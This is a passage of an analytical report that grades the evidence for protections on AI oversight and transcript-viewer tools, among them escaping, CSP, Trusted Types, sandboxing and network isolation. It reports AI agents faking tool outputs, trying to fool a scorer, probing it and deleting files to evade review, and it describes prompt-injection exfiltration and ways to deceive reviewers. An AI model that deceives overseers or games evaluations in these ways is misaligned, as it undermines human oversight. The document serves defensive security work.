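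Disconnecting an oversight tool from the internet would do much less against a misaligned agent than against an outsider stealing data. The thief has to send the data somewhere, but an agent that wants its work accepted succeeds as soon as the reviewer believes what the tool displays. Some outside attackers don't need to send data anywhere either. In the Lies-in-the-Loop attack on approval prompts, the harmful command ran on the developer's own computer.

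When the agent itself is the adversary, a complete display matters most because it gives the reviewer a chance to notice that the agent tried to hide something. Knowing who wrote what matters almost as much, but the display can do less to ensure it. When OpenAI's agents faked a tool's output, even a perfect display would have labelled it as tool output, because the harness had received it as such. Exposing the fake requires a log that the agent can't alter. Side effects do the same damage whether or not the agent is the adversary.

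### Objections to preparing for such an agent

An agent may not know which program will display its text or which commands will work in it, but it may try anyway. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running, and some crashed their own runs in the process.

The agents also became better informed. Some set up scripts to report back after they had submitted their work, and one script revealed the beginning of the command that started the real scorer. Many oversight tools are easier to learn about than this scorer because their source code is public. The objection is a good reason to expect many attempts to fail, but it doesn't justify leaving a known flaw in place.

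A stronger objection is that an attempt leaves evidence in the raw record, as long as the agent cannot change that record. In OpenAI's case, the agents could fake later tool calls, but the transcripts showed how they prepared the fakes. Some agents understood that the record could expose them, but the record does not deter an agent that tries anyway. One agent that wanted to delete its local files reasoned, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

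Evidence in the record also helps only after somebody looks at it, which is too late for an approval prompt. The behaviour AISI reported took place between 25 and 28 July, and unusual network traffic, not a transcript, alerted its security team. AISI has since reviewed around 40,000 old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR estimates that its six days of analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. Even so, most of its transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset.

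An agent that can lie has little need for a display flaw. In the July incidents, agents that tried to mislead people used invented identities and bland descriptions, not display flaws. Fixing displays is therefore not enough, but it is still necessary because reviewers can check a lie against other evidence only if their tools display that evidence accurately.

Display flaws still matter even though models that read the raw text now do much of the monitoring. Rendering doesn't affect these monitors, but they can make mistakes, and the people who check their warnings need a display they can trust.

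## Which protections for oversight tools have public evidence

Developers can protect a display in many ways, but the published evidence for these protections is uneven. It comes in four grades:

- controlled measurement, where researchers tested a protection under fixed conditions and counted the results;
- a long field record, where many products have used a protection for years and somebody has counted how it performed;
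- fixes after individual flaws, where a vendor used a protection to repair a known flaw, or a flaw exposed a weakness in the protection;
- argument only, where the case rests on how the protection works.

A high grade reflects the amount of evidence, not how well the protection works. For example, content security policies have one of the longest field records, and much of that record documents failures.

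### Plain text with escaping by default

A viewer can display an agent's output as plain text by escaping every special character. When escaping is the default, the software that builds the page escapes all text it inserts unless a developer turns this off. If a developer forgets about the problem, the page then shows stray symbols instead of running a script embedded in the output.

The right escaping depends on where the text is going. OWASP advises developers to encode a model's output differently for a web page and for a database query. Escaping for a web page leaves terminal control codes and invisible characters unchanged, so tools also need to encode those as visible text.

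Displaying output as plain text also stops images from loading and keeps a misplaced code-block marker visible to the reviewer. But headings, tables and links then appear as raw notation. That hardly matters to someone investigating an incident, but it makes a long report from an agent tiring to read.

Escaping often fails because a developer bypasses it, as Discourse's developers did by marking the model's reply as safe. In a worse case, the approval page in PraisonAI, an open-source toolkit for building agents, inserted the details of a proposed tool call as raw HTML, according to GitLab's *GHSA-63v4-w882-g4x2* (2026). Any script in those details ran as soon as a person opened the page to inspect the request, and could submit the approval itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3503* adds that the agent could then run the dangerous tool with the privileges of the PraisonAI process. The published demonstration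 stopped at the approval and did not run the command.

Of the flaws described here, this one defeats human approval most directly, because opening the request, as the reviewer rightly did before deciding, was enough to approve it.

The evidence for escaping comes mainly from fixes such as the one in Discourse. These show that escaping stops a particular attack in a particular place, but not how often developers who rely on it miss a place that needs it, which matters more for a tool with dozens of pages.

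### Sanitising libraries

Most chat windows cannot use plain text because readers expect formatting. A sanitising library removes any HTML tags and attributes that are not on a permitted list.

An HTML sanitizing library's list of allowed tags may not suit an oversight tool. The library used in GitLab Duo let image tags through, as the library's developers intended, but they had not designed it for text written by an agent with access to secrets.

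PraisonAI's sanitiser did nothing in a default installation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40112* (2026), an advisory dated 10 April, describes a web page that displayed an agent's output as HTML after passing it through a sanitising function. The function needed a separate library, nh3, which PraisonAI did not list among its required or optional components. Without nh3, the function returned the HTML unchanged. Anyone who could influence what the agent read, for example through a website, could get a script to run in the browser of whoever viewed the output.

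A normal PraisonAI installation lacked this protection because it did not include nh3, which the sanitiser needed. Someone checking the source code would still have found the call to the sanitiser, and a developer who already had nh3 installed would have seen it work.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2910* (2026) proposes that the program stop with an error if nh3 is missing. This is the right choice for an oversight tool, because an administrator will soon notice a page that fails to load but may never notice a sanitiser that does nothing. The entry also proposes adding sanitising to a second copy of the page's code that PraisonAI generates on deployment.

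The approval-page flaw was separate from this one and became public two months later. Protections in one view did not cover another, as was also the case with OpenAI's browser, phone and Mac apps.

### Content security policy

A content security policy can restrict scripts as well as images. The browser applies it after hostile text has reached the page, so it is a backup for escaping and sanitising. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) likewise recommends it as a second line of defence.

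A traditional policy lists the sites that scripts may come from. Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google used the company's search index to find 26,011 different policies on about 1.68 million hosts, then checked them for known weaknesses. Of the policies that tried to limit scripts, 94.68% were ineffective.

About 91% of all the policies failed in a simple way, by allowing either scripts written directly into the page, where injected scripts often appear, or scripts from any site. At least 51% of the remaining, stricter policies also had a hole. Sometimes a permitted site returned a script whose contents depended on the request, so an attacker could choose what the script did. Fourteen of the fifteen sites that policies most often permitted for scripts had an unsafe function. Microsoft 365 Copilot's list of image sites failed in a similar way.

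The study also found that 99.34% of hosts with a policy got no benefit from it against XSS. This figure includes any hosts that used a policy for another purpose, such as forcing encrypted connections, so the 94.68% figure is a fairer measure of how often attempts to block scripts failed.

*Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used the Internet Archive to trace the security policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. Site operators struggled for years to introduce policies that restricted content. Some lists of allowed domains looked secure but contained expired or misspelled domains, which gave attackers a way to bypass the restrictions.

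Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing site lists with nonces, which are unpredictable values that the server uses only once. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on each of the page's own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that have it. This suits a transcript viewer well because the server creates the nonce when a reviewer opens the page, so an agent that wrote its text earlier cannot know it.

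Nonces have spread, but most content security policies still lack them. HTTP Archive's *Security* reports that 21.9% of websites had a policy in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Among policies with rules for scripts, about 20% used nonces and 92% contained `unsafe-inline`, the setting that allows scripts written directly into the page. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, which used a crawl from 13 June 2026, found nonces in 24.7% of 170,057 policies and `unsafe-inline` in 46.8%.

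The figures for unsafe-inline probably differ so much because Report URI counted every policy, including those with no rules for scripts. Neither figure measures the share of insecure sites, since modern browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also contains a nonce. An administrator therefore has to read the whole policy to know whether a viewer is protected.

### Trusted Types

Many web pages build part of their content in the browser. A chat page, for instance, may receive a reply in pieces and convert its markdown to HTML as the pieces arrive. If the page's own code then inserts hostile text as HTML, the result is called DOM-based XSS.

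Trusted Types is a browser feature that a site turns on through its content security policy. The browser then blocks code from inserting text as HTML unless the text has first gone through a function the developers have approved, such as a sanitiser. If a developer forgets this step, the browser raises an error instead of leaving the page vulnerable.

Google has the best field record for this safe-by-default approach. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* gives these figures from the company:

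- XSS accounted for 30% of Google's payments to outside researchers for reporting flaws in 2018, and for 4.1% in 2023.
- All the remaining reports came from services that Google had not yet moved to Trusted Types.
- Google knew of no XSS of any kind in the services it had moved during the previous three years.
- It found no DOM-based XSS in more than 130 services that it had moved since 2019.

These figures are second-hand, and Report URI sells a service for monitoring content security policies. It misreads the drop from 30% to 4.1% in the share of payments for this class of flaw as a fall of roughly 86% in the flaws themselves. The share can also fall when a company pays more for other flaws. The absence of reports from the services that had moved is better evidence.

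Even so, the record does not show how much Trusted Types contributed, because all nine Google services that Report URI examined also used nonces. A small project such as OpenClaw Dashboard might also do less well with the same tools, because Google has far more security engineers.

Trusted Types has two limits. A developer can approve a function that lets everything through, and the feature does not check HTML that a server assembles before sending the page. PraisonAI's server assembled its output page this way, so Trusted Types would not have blocked a script there, although a Content Security Policy with nonces could have.

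Adoption is low among websites in general. Report URI's 2026 crawl found the setting that enforces Trusted Types in only 318 policies, or 0.2%.

### Sandboxed frames

A frame is a web page displayed inside another one. A sandboxed frame starts with most of its abilities turned off, and the developer turns on the ones it needs. A viewing tool can show an agent's chart or formatted report in a sandboxed frame to keep any script in it away from the rest of the page.

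The protection depends on the origin, the combination of protocol, site name and port that a browser uses to decide which pages may read each other's data. One sandbox setting lets the frame run scripts, and another lets it keep its normal origin. If the framed content comes from the viewer's origin and has both permissions, the sandbox protects almost nothing, because a script inside the frame can act as part of the viewer, with access to the reviewer's session.

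Serving the agent's content from a separate origin avoids this. A script in the frame may still run, but the browser treats it as part of another site, which should hold no session tokens or transcripts.

Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for chatting with AI models, had a setting that controlled whether frames could keep the platform's origin. NVD's *CVE-2026-26193 Detail* (2026) explains that the setting did not apply to one kind of embedded content, which could always run scripts and keep that origin. A user could edit a stored conversation to put such content in a response, and its script ran when someone opened the conversation. The script also ran in shared conversations, so an attacker could send a link to other users of the same installation.

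Version 0.6.44 fixed the flaw, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2760* (2026) rates as high severity (7.3 out of 10). The attack used an edited record rather than a reply written by a model, but the viewer could not distinguish the two. Anyone who had turned the permission off had good reason to think the frames were safe, and could have discovered otherwise only by testing the frame itself.

The two permissions very often appear together. In HTTP Archive's mobile data for 2025, 98.5% of sandboxed frames could run scripts and 97.8% could keep their origin. The combination is much less dangerous when the framed page comes from another site, as an embedded video or advertisement usually does. But a developer who copies a typical sandbox setting from the web into a transcript viewer may well copy the unsafe combination.

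Open WebUI's fix is evidence about sandbox settings. The way browsers work gives good reason to use a separate origin, but none of the work described here tests this in a transcript viewer.

### A viewer with no outbound network access

An organisation can also run its viewer on a network that allows connections only to the transcript store. Pictures, diagrams and scripts then cannot contact an outside server, whichever part of the viewer makes the request. This covers more than a content security policy does, including background programs that index or convert transcripts, provided they run under the same network restriction.

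Isolation can be incomplete. Cato AI Labs got data out of Microsoft's supposedly isolated code interpreter. A permitted server that fetches outside addresses would also defeat an oversight tool's isolation, just as it defeated image allowlists. A reviewer who copies a link into an ordinary browser bypasses the isolation too.

Isolation has no effect on attacks that need no outside connection. The script on PraisonAI's approval page only had to contact PraisonAI, and hidden text works just as well on a computer with no internet connection. An isolated viewer therefore protects secrets much better than it protects the reviewer's judgement.

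The case for isolating viewers is an argument, without direct tests. The closest measurement concerns network limits on the agent itself.

### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies how often an agent leaks data without any sign of it in the reply. The agent had a tool for making web requests. When a user asked it to summarise a page, its software automatically fetched the page and gave the model the title, description and other text. The researchers planted an instruction in part of this text telling the agent to send private data from its context to their server.

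The researchers tried four places for the instruction, with and without a redirect to the page, and with the data sent either all at once or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. A request reached their server in 423 runs (88.1%), which the paper's abstract gives as a probability of about 0.89. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, no request reached the server.

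Sending the data all at once worked in 238 of 240 runs. Sending it in pieces worked in only 185 of 240, but it made each request look less suspicious to a filter that examines requests one at a time. The study's measure of leakage within the first three requests is unreliable, because for split data it is lower than the figure for the first request alone, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

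In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless. The abstract describes this as checks on the output text missing 95% of attacks, but the paper does not describe any particular checking program. The figure is better understood as the share of successful attacks that even a perfect check of the reply would have missed, because the reply contained nothing for it to find.

Network records revealed these attacks because the agent sent the data out in a tool call before it wrote its reply. The agent could omit the request from its summary, but the request still had to reach a server, which logged it. A reviewer who read only the agent's replies would have missed nearly all the leaks. The tool calls could have been seen in a full transcript if the harness had recorded them properly.

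The researchers owned the receiving server, so they could count any request that arrived there as an attack. A company's network monitor has to pick out a bad request among many ordinary ones without having the attacker's address in advance, so it may miss some leaks.

Lan and colleagues also tested defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
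| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| The labels and the instruction together | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted sites | 0% |
| A filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |
| A filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking values | 0% |

The contrast between instructing the model and restricting the network is convincing, because a network rule works whether or not the model cooperates. Each result of zero is less impressive on its own. The researchers chose an attacker's address that was clearly outside the permitted list, so the list only had to work as designed, and the filter for suspicious addresses looked for a word that the attack's address happened to contain.

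The results for the last two filters are also odd. These filters inspect a request after the model has made it, yet the model attempted a request in only 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the filter for random-looking values. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking values when monitored, but does not explain how it could have detected the monitoring. These two results should carry little weight until someone replicates them.

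The experiment made the attack easy by using one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a minimal system prompt and the private data directly in its context. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test any. The 88.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a commercial agent.

The network result applies to viewers better than the leak rate does. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can get past a list of permitted sites through a compromised legitimate site or a redirect from a trusted one. A transcript viewer may need to reach only one or two internal servers, so its list can give an attacker far fewer sites to exploit.

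### Automated tests with hostile output

A developer can test a viewer by loading harmful text into it and checking what happens. Two NVIDIA projects provide much of what this test would need, although both test the agent or model that writes the text, not the viewer.

The first is garak, an open-source program for finding weaknesses in language models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts. Probes send a model prompts designed to provoke a certain kind of bad output, and detectors check the reply for it. The detectors cover terminal escape sequences and markdown images whose addresses could carry private data.

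Many detectors search for fixed patterns. Padmakumar and colleagues consider these detectors accurate for the patterns they target, but warn that they can miss harmful output in other forms and can count some refusals as successful attacks. A detector may also flag output that would do little damage, such as a code that only changes the colour of text, or an image address with a placeholder instead of private data.

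Test results also depend on the strength of the attacks, so a model that passes one set of probes may fail a stronger set. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a model to write attacks and tested it on six kinds of output absent from its training, including escape sequences. Its attacks succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the same model before training.

The second project, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), tests a whole agent, NVIDIA's research assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. The researchers inserted hostile text directly into the search results, so that an attack could not fail just because the search missed the planted document. They then checked the assistant's text at three stages, ending with the finished report.

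The tests covered 22 scenarios in 2,310 runs. Some scenarios tested whether an attacker could insert an unrelated link, an image URL containing user details, or a script into the report. For attacks hidden in search results, the average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 at the first stage to 0.17 in the final report. The later rewriting removed much of the hostile material, though nobody had designed it as a security filter.

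Adding an instruction not to include unrelated links or text cut the risk by about half in the scenarios where Ghosh and colleagues tried it, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. They did not measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful. A language model did much of the scoring, and its scores exactly matched a human's for 76.8% of 99 sampled reports, so small differences between scores mean little.

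Neither project shows what happens when a person opens the output. Proper escaping in the viewer would make a script in the report harmless, but without it the viewer could be vulnerable even if the agent passed nearly every test. Lee and Kang's study of markdown renderers comes closer to testing a viewer, but it checked for broken formatting, not leaks or scripts.

Ghosh and colleagues have published 10,796 recorded runs of the assistant, including attacks and harmless requests. A developer could load these into a viewer, record every network request it makes, and compare what it displays with the raw record. PraisonAI's sanitiser shows why this test should use a fresh default installation, and Open WebUI's frames show why it should try each security setting on and off. The test could reveal flaws, but passing it would not prove that a viewer has none.

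### How far evidence from ordinary websites carries over

Nearly all the large-scale evidence on content security policies and Trusted Types comes from ordinary websites. Browsers handle a script the same way whether a forum member or an agent wrote it, so the evidence that these protections stop scripts when correctly configured applies almost completely to transcript viewers.

Evidence about how often people configure a Content Security Policy correctly carries over less well from public websites to internal viewers. A public website may load scripts for advertising and visitor statistics from many companies, and Report URI notes that operators keep unsafe-inline partly because removing it can break scripts they have forgotten about. An internal viewer usually has fewer scripts, so a strict policy should be easier to write. But small teams build many agent tools in a hurry, and the chat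 page in OpenCode had no policy.

A failure rate that would be acceptable when blocking hostile text in news site comments could be much too high in a transcript viewer. Reviewers open some transcripts because an agent has behaved suspiciously, so the pages they read are more likely than average to contain an attack. Their accounts also often have wide access.

The website studies count only scripts that run, but a page with no XSS can still hide text from a reviewer or show a forged entry as genuine. Sanitising can itself hide part of an agent's message. The viewing tool can avoid this by marking each removal and keeping the raw record one click away, but the studies provide no evidence on how well that works.

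### The evidence by protection

The table grades each protection by the best evidence described for it and lists its main known failure or limit. The grade also indicates when the evidence concerns something other than a viewer.

| Protection | Grade | Main failure or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with escaping by default | Fixes after individual flaws | Developers can bypass it, as in Discourse |
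| Sanitising library | Fixes after individual flaws | PraisonAI's did nothing in a default installation |
| Content security policy | Long field record, from ordinary websites | In 2016, 94.68% of policies that tried to limit scripts were ineffective |
| Trusted Types | Long field record, from Google and reported second-hand | Does not cover HTML built on the server |
| Sandboxed frame | Fixes after individual flaws | Open WebUI ignored its own sandbox setting |
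| Separate origin for the frame | Argument only | Does not stop misleading content inside the frame |
| Viewer with no outbound network access | Argument only; controlled measurement for an agent's own requests | Does not stop attacks that stay inside the tool |
| Automated tests with hostile output | Argument only; controlled measurement for models and agents | Cannot show that a viewer has no flaws |
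| List of permitted image sites | Fixes after individual flaws | Permitted Microsoft services passed data on |
| Signed image proxy | Fixes after individual flaws | The order of signed images spelled out private text |
| No images | Fixes after individual flaws | Leaves links, and other components may still load pictures |
| Fetching only addresses already public | Argument only | Blocks new and internal pictures |
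| Visible encoding of control characters | Fixes after individual flaws | Clutters coloured output and progress bars |
| Warnings about hidden or reordered text | Fixes after individual flaws | GitHub's warning missed a look-alike letter |
| Hash-chained log | Controlled measurement | Verifies entries that were false from the start |
| Separate log kept outside the harness | Controlled measurement | Needs adjusting for each new harness |
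| Approval prompt written from the action itself | Controlled measurement | People shown the exact details still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests |
| Binding an approval to one action | Controlled measurement | Does not cover side effects of the approved command |
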